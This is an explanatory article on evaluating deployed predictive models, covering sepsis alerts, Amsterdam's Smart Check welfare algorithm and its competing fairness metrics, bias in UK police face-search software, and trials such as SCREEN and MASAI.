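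Averaging many results does not predict how well a model will work at the next hospital. The pooled AUROC for Epic's version 1 was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. That interval describes only the uncertainty about the average, and five of the eleven results that went into the average lie outside it.

Patel and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to run a model silently before anyone acts on its predictions, and to budget for a proper local study. The hospital can then choose its own definition of the outcome, set a threshold that produces no more alerts than its staff can handle, and count false alarms as its nurses will experience them. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly skip this local testing.

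The test need not take long at a large hospital. MetroHealth recorded 1,850 usable sepsis cases in just over a year, so it would reach the old minimum of 100 cases in about three weeks. Small hospitals would need longer to collect enough cases. The two smallest in Dutta and colleagues' study together had 102 cases in five and a half months under the Sepsis-3 definition, and only 19 under SEP-1.

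## How do false positives and false negatives fall on different groups?

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients learns how many false alarms to expect, but the total doesn't show whether most of them fall on one group. The same problem arises in welfare and policing, where a false positive can get an innocent person investigated. Amsterdam spent years trying to build a welfare model that would spread such mistakes fairly, and it let outsiders examine the results.

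Amsterdam's Smart Check model estimated whether a welfare application was "investigation-worthy", meaning that it deserved a closer look because it might contain a mistake. The city had reason to be careful. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an algorithm played a leading role in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tens of thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud and the government resigned. Amsterdam hired consultants, spoke to academics and consulted a council of welfare recipients, which was sharply critical.

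### Smart Check's first test

Before Smart Check, city employees screened applications and passed the doubtful ones to an investigator, who could ask applicants for bank statements, summon them or visit their homes. The city wanted the model to take over the screening, flag fewer people than its staff did, find more real problems among those it flagged, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model used 15 inputs and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Nationality and gender were not among the inputs, though the developers knew that other inputs could act as proxies for them. The inputs covered income, assets, housing and earlier benefits, according to the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms.

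The city trained the model on its own past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to apply it to foreigners, the model would have learned to do the same, and the resulting flags would have counted as correct in a test against those labels.

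Next, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged. This had no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The caseworkers' own screening was also biased. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants, if anything, less often than Dutch ones.

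### Four measures of the same decisions

Lighthouse Reports published several error rates for the first version of the model, which readers can use to work out what happened to every 1,000 applicants. For example, the model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants, or 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants who were not investigation-worthy. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that 40.3% of non-Dutch applicants were not investigation-worthy, so 59.7% were.

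| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| **Investigation-worthy, flagged** | 354 | 209 |
| **Not investigation-worthy, flagged** | 177 | 137 |
| **Investigation-worthy, not flagged** | 243 | 261 |
| **Not investigation-worthy, not flagged** | 226 | 393 |

These counts give four ways to compare the groups.

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share flagged** | All flagged / everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
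| **False positive rate** | Wrongly flagged / all who were not investigation-worthy | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| **False discovery rate** | Wrongly flagged / all flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| **Wrongly flagged share** | Wrongly flagged / everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three measures. Among applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, the model was far more likely to flag those who were not Dutch. Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, meaning that when the model flagged them, it was more often mistaken.

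Each measure reflects a different idea of fairness. Statistical parity means that the model flags an equal share of each group, so the office investigates every group at the same rate. (The impact ratio in hiring audits similarly compares selection rates.) An equal false positive rate means that people who have done nothing wrong are equally likely to be flagged, whichever group they belong to. An equal false discovery rate means that a flag is equally reliable for every group, so an investigator has no reason to take it more seriously for one group than for another.

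Amsterdam chose the wrongly flagged share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It argued that using the false discovery rate would focus too narrowly on efficiency. The choice is defensible, but the wrongly flagged share is calculated over everyone in the group, including people the model correctly flagged. Even if both groups had a share of 13.70%, the false positive rate would be 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, because a smaller part of the non-Dutch group had nothing wrong.

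False negatives, unlike false positives, were more common for Dutch applicants. The model missed 56% of investigation-worthy applications from Dutch people and 41% of those from non-Dutch people. A missed mistake may spare the applicant an investigation, but it can also let debts build up, which the city wanted to prevent by catching mistakes early.

Lighthouse Reports does not specify whether these figures come from the training data or from the test on later applications. The gap between the groups in the share of people wrongly flagged matches the 30% found in that test, but the high proportion of cases worth investigating resembles the training data. The figures are therefore useful for comparing the groups, but they don't show how many people the model would flag in everyday use.

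### What cannot be equal when prevalence differs

The false positive rate (FPR) is tied to the other measures by their definitions. Let *p* be the prevalence, here the share of applications that are investigation-worthy, and let *N* be the number of people in the group. The number of true positives is sensitivity × *pN*. Because PPV is the share of correct flags, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for each true one. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the condition gives:

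FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

For non-Dutch applicants, prevalence was 59.7%, PPV 66.7% and sensitivity 59.2%, so the formula gives a false positive rate of 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 43.9%. For Dutch applicants, the values were 47.0%, 60.4% and 44.4%, and the formula gives 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 25.9%. Both results match the published rates. Because the formula follows from the definitions, this match shows only that the published figures are consistent with each other.

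Suppose two groups differ in prevalence, and the model finds at least some true cases in each group and makes at least one false positive. Then PPV, sensitivity and the false positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups. If PPV and sensitivity are equal, the difference in prevalence makes the false positive rates differ. Any two of the three measures can be equal, and all three can be equal if the model makes no false positives.

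The first factor accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates in Amsterdam. It was 1.67 times as large for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones, and the false positive rate was 1.70 times as large. PPV and sensitivity also differed between the groups, but their effects nearly cancelled out.

The gap may still be unfair, because the prevalence in the formula comes from caseworkers' labels. If caseworkers judged foreigners more harshly, the true difference in prevalence between the groups may be smaller or absent, and no calculation using only those labels can show whether this happened.

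Reducing bias on one measure does not always increase it on another, although Lighthouse Reports says it does and compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole. The figures for Smart Check provide a counterexample, in which the city hypothetically picks a quarter of the flagged non-Dutch applicants at random and cancels their flags.

| | Non-Dutch, before | Non-Dutch, after | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
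| **Share flagged** | 53.0% | 39.8% | 34.6% |
| **False positive rate** | 43.9% | 32.9% | 25.9% |
| **Sensitivity** | 59.2% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| **Wrongly flagged share** | 17.7% | 13.3% | 13.7% |
| **False discovery rate** | 33.3% | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Four gaps shrink and the fifth stays the same. No city should do this, because it treats people differently by nationality and discards correct flags as well as wrong ones. But the example shows that a model can become more equal on one measure without becoming less equal on another. A better way would be to find an input that corrects mistakes about the group they harm most.

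Once sensitivity is equal in the example, the city can no longer avoid a trade-off. To keep sensitivity equal and also lower the non-Dutch false positive rate to 25.9%, it has to remove more false positives from that group. This reduces the non-Dutch false discovery rate to about 28%, which widens the gap with the Dutch rate of 39.6%.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

Amsterdam tried to correct the model by giving more weight in the training data to Western applicants who warranted investigation and non-Western applicants who did not, and less weight to the other two groups.

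Reweighting the training data can give both groups the same share of investigation-worthy cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 45 of 100 Western applicants are labelled investigation-worthy. Counting each of the 60 as 0.875 of a case and each of the other 40 as about 1.19 brings the non-Western share to 52.5%. Weights of about 1.17 for the 45 and 0.86 for the other 55 bring the Western share to 52.5% too. An input that only indicates nationality then no longer helps the model predict the label, so the model is less likely to rely on it. Reweighting does not correct any individual label that a caseworker got wrong.

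The city tried to correct only for nationality, and on its chosen measure the correction worked. Almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the false discovery rate, the share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly, grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened. Men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before.

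From June to August 2023 (April to July, according to the city's register), the city used the new version on all incoming applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation, but only after an employee checked whether the case deserved one. A second employee then investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Investigations increased, but investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports' other account, the whole project ended in the fall of 2024.

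The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still says that the model judges applications better than a staff member and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot contradicted the first claim and gave good reason to doubt the second.

### Why the bias may have reversed

The threshold was probably too low. The model was trained on data in which most cases were worth investigating, so it gave high scores to too many ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

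Reweighting may have overcorrected, since it lowered the scores of non-Western applicants relative to Western ones, and the bias moved in that direction. But overcorrection does not explain the gender result. Reweighting had not changed men's risk of being wrongly flagged, yet women were worse off in the pilot, so something else must have changed between the two tests.

Lower prevalence in live use does not explain the reversal by itself either. Suppose reweighting had equalised the shares of applicants wrongly flagged in data where a higher proportion of non-Dutch applicants were investigation-worthy. The non-Dutch false positive rate would still have been higher than the Dutch rate. If prevalence had then fallen to a low level in both groups while the false positive rates stayed the same, non-Dutch applicants would again have been wrongly flagged more often. The reversal therefore requires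 a change in the false positive rates.

This could have happened for several reasons. The people who applied in the summer of 2023 may have differed from those who applied two years earlier. Staff may have judged flagged cases differently once their decisions had consequences. Chance may also have contributed, since a three-month pilot has few wrong flags in some groups. The evidence does not show which reason mattered most. It is also flawed, because the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data when it re-ran parts of the analysis.

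Running both versions of the model on the same pilot applications would separate the effect of reweighting from the effect of a change in applicants. The city could also have asked staff to judge a random sample of applications without knowing which the model had flagged. That would have shown the false negatives as well, and allowed a comparison with the caseworkers, which the pilot lacked because the model had completely replaced their screening.

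### Face searches in police records

In Amsterdam, some groups' applications were labelled worth investigating more often than others'. Testers of a face-search system used by British police found large gaps between groups, even though they kept conditions the same for each group.

When police have a photo of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera, they can compare it with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. Forces make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores each custody photo for similarity and returns those above a threshold. A trained operator and then an investigating officer look at the candidates.

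The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) tested the software, made by Cognitec. The laboratory used a database of about 180,000 custody photos and photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets. The database had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people, and equal numbers of men and women.

The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photo was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photo was not. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return someone with a match score above the threshold.

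| Threshold | True match found, all groups | False positives, all groups | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.90** | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **0.85** | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| **0.80** | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| **0.75** | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
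| **0.70** | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. An evaluator who broke the results down only by ethnicity, or only by gender, would miss how badly the software did on Black women.

News reports have often given the gap as a ratio. At 0.80, Black women's rate was almost 100 times white women's rate of 0.1%. That ratio is imprecise because the white women's rate has a standard error as large as the rate itself. Lowering the threshold reduces the ratio to about 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.70 but widens the gap from about 10 to 57 percentage points, so the ratio alone would make the lowest threshold look the fairest.

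Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes all false positives, which is the exception in the formula above, but makes false negatives unequal across groups. At that setting, the software found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white ones and 86.9% of Black ones. On these photos, a middle setting of 0.85 looks attractive because, compared with 0.80, it loses 16 true matches in every 1,000 but cuts false positives from 27 to 2.

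These rates will differ in real use. The test photos were mostly sharp and well framed, while the police often have only a blurred still. The real database is about a hundred times as large as the test one, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike, and it has a different mix of people.

A false match mainly harms someone whose photo is in the database. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear as the top candidate, which depended heavily on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the false top candidates. This fell to 9% when the searches followed the pattern of arrests. The laboratory concluded that the choice of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

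In the arrest figures the laboratory used, Black women make up about 1% of arrests but 9% of the false candidates, about nine times their share of arrests. White men make up 69% of arrests and 29% of the false candidates.

### A higher threshold for one month

The Home Office commissioned the tests in the winter of 2023. *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, states that the department received the first findings in March 2024 and that ministers learned of the bias in October. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the report became public in December. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the findings only about a week earlier. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

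Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that police chiefs had known about the findings of bias for more than a year, since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men.

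The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. The figures do not show how many of those lost matches pointed to the right person.

The laboratory's results allow a rough estimate of how many searches originally returned only the wrong people. Suppose the higher threshold performed as 0.90 did in the test, finding 92% of true matches and no false ones. If 14% of searches still returned someone, then about 15% of all searches had a true match to find. Originally 56% of searches returned someone, so about 41% of all searches would have returned only the wrong people. In practice, poor photos lower the scores of true matches, so the higher threshold probably missed more than 8% of them. The police could have checked this by following up a sample of the lost leads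 before they reversed the decision.

The forces reasonably argued that many false positives are acceptable if an officer can dismiss each one in a few minutes and a true match may identify a rapist. But this depends on officers checking matches carefully, which the laboratory did not test. The argument is also based only on the total harm, although some groups bear much more of it than others.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police were using. According to the Home Office's summary, the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where Black women had a false positive rate of at least 9.9%. These results are hard to reconcile with the summary's description of the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

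### Inspections and a replacement in 2026

The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, and the inspectorate's report appeared in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian, some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with photos that were blurred or showed several faces.

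These findings weaken the argument for a low threshold, which assumed that officers would catch the software's mistakes. They also affect how much weight to give earlier assurances that nobody had come to harm. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attributed this more to luck than design. Inspectors have since found that police do not always record their searches, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-recognition software. Without a record, inspectors will not learn that a match led to a wrongful investigation, and the person investigated may never learn it either.

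CaraComp also gives the inspectorate's figures for the year to March 2026, when 74% of 291,341 searches returned at least one possible match. That is above both the 14% under the higher threshold and the earlier 56%. Different photos or a different mix of cases might explain some of the increase, but the increase suggests that police have not gone back to the higher threshold.

The data protection regulator has also audited five police forces. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published in November, the government announced plans for a law on the technology and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

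A better algorithm may remove much of the problem. The police were using old software from Cognitec, whose later versions made fewer mistakes. The software's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 update to 0.5% in a 2024 version, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the new algorithm has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant differences between groups.

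The Home Office planned to begin operational tests of the replacement in early 2026, but in November the inspectors still described an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The replacement will also need a threshold. The Home Office intends to base its recommended settings on the laboratory's evidence, but leaves later changes to the police as "a matter of operational policy".

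## Does using the model lead to better decisions?

The laboratory's tests of the police's face-search software could not show how carefully officers would check the matches. The same problem arises with any model whose estimates people act on. Net benefit doesn't solve this problem, because it is estimated before the model is used and assumes that people act on every flag.

An impact evaluation measures what happens when people use a model and compares this with what would have happened without it. The comparison is the difficult part, and Amsterdam's live pilot lacked one.

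### Why an accurate model may not help

Staff may already know what a model predicts. To be useful, a clinical risk score has to identify patients whom the doctor has misjudged. In the MARS-ED trial, emergency doctors saw a machine-learning score of how badly each patient was likely to fare. Its AUROC was 0.84, at least as good as the doctors' intuition, according to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026). But the score changed the treatment plan for only 1 of 644 patients, and some doctors rated its added value as low.

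Staff may also ignore a model's advice. *AI predicts blood clot risk in hospitalized children* (VUMC News, 2023) describes a model that researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center built from records of more than 110,000 admissions. The model recalculates each child's risk of a blood clot every day. Vanderbilt Health reports that in a 15-month trial, most clinicians did not follow the model's recommendations for preventive treatment. They may have had good reasons, since blood thinners can cause bleeding and there was no standard approach to preventing clots in children.

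Sometimes staff follow a model's advice and it doesn't help the patient. At the University of Chicago, a model's risk score triggered a visit from a kidney specialist, who checked the patient's fluids and drug doses. In a randomised trial with 180 patients, the visits did not prevent rises in creatinine, a blood marker of kidney damage, according to ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial*. Making the model more accurate won't help if the visits don't protect the kidneys.

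Finally, people may trust a model too much, which researchers call automation bias. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers, and a program marks 70 of the same 100. If their misses are unrelated and she examines every scan as carefully as before, the program will mark 14 of the 20 cancers she would have missed, so together they can find 94. If she looks only where the program has left a mark, she will find at most 70, which is fewer than she finds alone, even though the program is just as accurate as before.

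### Running the model silently

A hospital can run a model silently on current patients before staff see its scores. No formal guidelines exist for this, according to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*.

Silent running can reveal serious faults. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting kidney obstruction in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in silent running, no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney had the obstruction, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected these problems, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent data.

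The threshold may also be at fault. Google's mammography system had higher sensitivity than the first radiologist in a test on 115,973 old mammograms. Twelve NHS sites then ran it on 9,266 new cases without acting on its results. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that the data had shifted enough that the system needed a new threshold.

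A silent run can also show that a model is unlikely to help. If doctors order antibiotics before nine out of ten correct sepsis alerts, the alerts can speed up treatment for at most one in ten of those patients. But a silent run can't show whether doctors would act on the remaining alerts. It also can't measure over-reliance, because doctors don't see the model's scores. For the same reason, silent running is safe for patients, as *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* points out.

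### Comparing before and after

The simplest way to measure a model's effect is to compare outcomes before and after staff can see its scores. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) did this with 6,217 sepsis patients for COMPOSER, a model that alerts nurses in two San Diego emergency departments. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports this study's result as a 17% relative reduction in deaths, after adjustment for patient mix, season and existing trends.

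Such adjustments can change the result, because death rates also change for other reasons. Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, studied the introduction of sepsis screening tools at three NHS trusts (organisations that run hospitals). One tool was on paper and two were digital. Before adjustment, the odds of death were lower at all three trusts after the tool was introduced. After adjustment for trends and patient mix, only one trust still had a clear reduction, of 17%. The estimated reductions at the other two, 7% and 4%, could easily be due to chance.

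An alert can also change which patients staff record as having sepsis. In *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection*, staff coded 2.6% of hospital stays as sepsis before a detection programme began and 4.5% afterwards. An algorithm flagged 9.2% of stays as sepsis in both periods. These figures are for stays that included at least one ward in the programme.

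Suppose a hospital codes 100 patients as having sepsis, and 20 of them die. After the alerts start, it also codes 70 patients with milder illness, 4 of whom die. The death rate among coded patients falls from 20% to 14%, even if the alerts saved nobody. Honeyford and colleagues reduced the risk of such a misleading fall by counting deaths among all patients with infections that can lead to sepsis.

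Comparing patients whose alerts got a quick response with those whose alerts did not is even less reliable. The systematic review describes a study that reported 18.7% fewer deaths with another sepsis system when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. Staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or when an infection is obvious, and both could affect survival.

This kind of comparison can also make a helpful tool look harmful. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested a model at the University of California, Los Angeles that predicts death after surgery with an AUROC of 0.87. Anaesthetists reported evaluating 260 cases and taking extra measures in 35. Patients who received extra measures tended to have more complications, probably because doctors gave them to the sickest patients. The death rate did not change significantly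 while the tool was in use.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. The result is encouraging, but pooling can't remove a bias the studies share.

### Switching on alerts in stages

A hospital group that plans to use alerts everywhere can introduce them in stages, in random order, which is called a stepped-wedge trial. The SCREEN trial used this design in five Saudi hospitals. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes a plan to switch on the alerts in 45 wards, five at a time. The alert used a simple rule instead of a trained model. It went off when a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. The rule ran silently on wards that did not yet have the alerts.

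Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of 29,442 patients on wards with alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of 30,613 on wards without them. After adjustment for time period and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Two groups of wards each treat 1,000 patients per season. Without alerts, a worsening pandemic would raise the death rate from 2% in spring to 3% in summer and 4% in autumn. The alerts prevent a fifth of deaths. One group switches them on in summer and the other in autumn.

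| | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 20 deaths, no alerts | 24 deaths, alerts | 32 deaths, alerts |
| **Group 2** | 20 deaths, no alerts | 30 deaths, no alerts | 32 deaths, alerts |

The fair comparison is in summer, when 24 patients die with alerts and 30 without. In total, 88 of 3,000 patients die with alerts and 70 of 3,000 without, which makes the alerts seem harmful.

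SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and 11.8% of patients in the alert group had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of other patients. The adjusted result is plausible, but it therefore depends on how well the statistical model accounted for the pandemic.

The alerts did change care. After an alert, 14.4% of patients received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% when the alert was silent. But patients in the alert group were also more likely, after adjustment, to start dialysis, need an emergency resuscitation team or catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. Because the study tracked deaths and complications as well as treatment, it could detect these possible harms.

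### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Random assignment of individual patients avoids most of these problems, because the two groups receive care over the same period and differ only by chance. The largest such trial of AI in cancer screening is Sweden's MASAI, which assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard mammography between April 2021 and December 2022.

In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

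*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The false positives in the table are recalls minus cancers found.

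| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Women analysed** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Recalled for more tests** | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **False positives** | 772 | 765 |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| **Readings by radiologists** | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. About 30% of recalled women in the AI group had cancer, compared with 26% in the other group.

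The result for interval cancers is weaker than the news coverage suggested. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a press release from *The Lancet*, states that AI support reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and they did. This matters because if radiologists had trusted low scores too much, the cancers they missed should have appeared as interval cancers.

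The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total number of screen-detected and interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the standard group, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / 431, or 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening and only a third from having fewer interval cancers.

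Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 may be cancers that would have appeared after more than two years, in which case the women probably benefited from earlier treatment. Some may be overdiagnoses, cancers that would never have caused harm. Chance may also account for some of the difference.

Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is reasonable, but slow-growing cancers that never cause harm would also tend to be small. Later screening rounds should help settle the question. If the program mostly found cancers early, the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers in those rounds.

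MASAI tested a whole procedure, so its results can't separate the effect of highlighting suspicious areas from the effect of choosing which scans were read by two radiologists. The trial used one program and one type of mammography device in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), a radiologist noted that the trial did not evaluate cost-effectiveness or long-term outcomes.

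### A heart failure alert that made no difference

The REVEAL-HF trial randomly assigned hospital patients with heart failure to usual care or to an alert that showed their doctors each patient's estimated risk of dying within a year. The model's AUROC was 0.74 in the trial, according to Healio (2022). The alerts did not reduce deaths or readmissions, and patients in both groups went home on similar drugs.

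The cardiologist Harriette Van Spall offered several explanations in The Hospitalist's *No differences seen in discharge meds*. Nearly 75% of the patients were at low or very low risk, so the alerts could prevent few deaths. Most also had a type of heart failure for which, she said, a risk score would not change treatment. She added that many doctors find alerts annoying and that nobody knows how many pay attention to them.

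An alert may fail to improve care because doctors never read it or because they have no treatment to offer. Displaying the alert differently could help in the first case but not the second. Researchers can tell the two apart by recording who opens each alert and what they order next. In SCREEN, nurses acknowledged 73% of the visible alerts, so ignored alerts were not the main problem there.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients, in which a model read electrocardiograms and warned doctors about patients at high risk of death. The warnings reduced deaths, the trial's primary outcome. The two trials differ in too many ways to show why only one succeeded, but warnings about high-risk patients give doctors more reason to act than scores for people who are mostly at low risk.

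Designers can also link an alert to a specific action. *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism* (Walsh, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial of an alert about blood clots in adults. Doctors would see the alert only when they could start preventive treatment, because it appears only if the patient may be at high risk, is not already receiving that treatment, and has no medical reason to avoid it.

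### Are trials too slow?

Critics of trials object that developers may replace a model before the results arrive. The MASAI trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021, and its final results appeared in January 2026. It tested version 1.7 of Transpara, which is now at version 2.1. Epic replaced its first sepsis model after about four years.

How long a trial takes depends on how soon its outcome can be measured and how quickly it enrolls patients. MASAI needed two years of follow-up because interval cancers take time to appear. Doctors in an emergency department decide within hours whether to change a treatment plan, so a trial that measures those decisions needs much less follow-up. The Chicago kidney trial took more than five years because it enrolled fewer than three patients a month.

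Evidence about an old version can also partly carry over to a new one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara on old mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were almost the same, 44.5% and 45.0%. If radiologists use both versions in the same way, the newer one will probably do at least as well at finding cancers, but this comparison gives no reason to expect fewer interval cancers. It also can't show whether radiologists would trust the new version more and check its low scores less carefully.

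Cheaper methods can help researchers decide which models deserve a randomised trial. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent running and off-policy evaluation first. Off-policy evaluation uses old records to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed the model. Researchers find past patients whose doctors did what the model would have advised, and give more weight to the kinds of patient for whom this was rare. The estimate is reliable only if the records contain every important reason for the doctors' choices. If doctors withheld a drug from patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, the drug will seem to work better than it does.

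A hospital can also make randomisation part of routine use. After a major update, its software could show the alert for a random half of patients and hide it for the rest until the difference between the two groups is clear. This is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the alert helps, as is usual with a new model.

The amount of new evidence an update needs depends mostly on whether the update changes what people do. If Transpara's scores improve slightly, most of MASAI's evidence still applies. Using Transpara to replace the last human reader would require a new trial, because in MASAI at least one radiologist read each mammogram.

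## How is a model monitored once it is in use?

A trial or a silent run measures a model over a limited period, and conditions can change afterwards. A hospital may open a cancer ward, a laboratory may buy new machines, or a recession may begin. Owners therefore need to keep evaluating a model for as long as people use it, and to decide in advance what they will do if the results get worse.

### Checks that need no outcomes

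Some results are available within minutes, while others take as long as the outcome itself.

| What the owner checks | When the result is available | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | At once | A laboratory starts reporting a blood test in a different unit |
| **Scores** | At once | Every patient's estimate rises after a software update |
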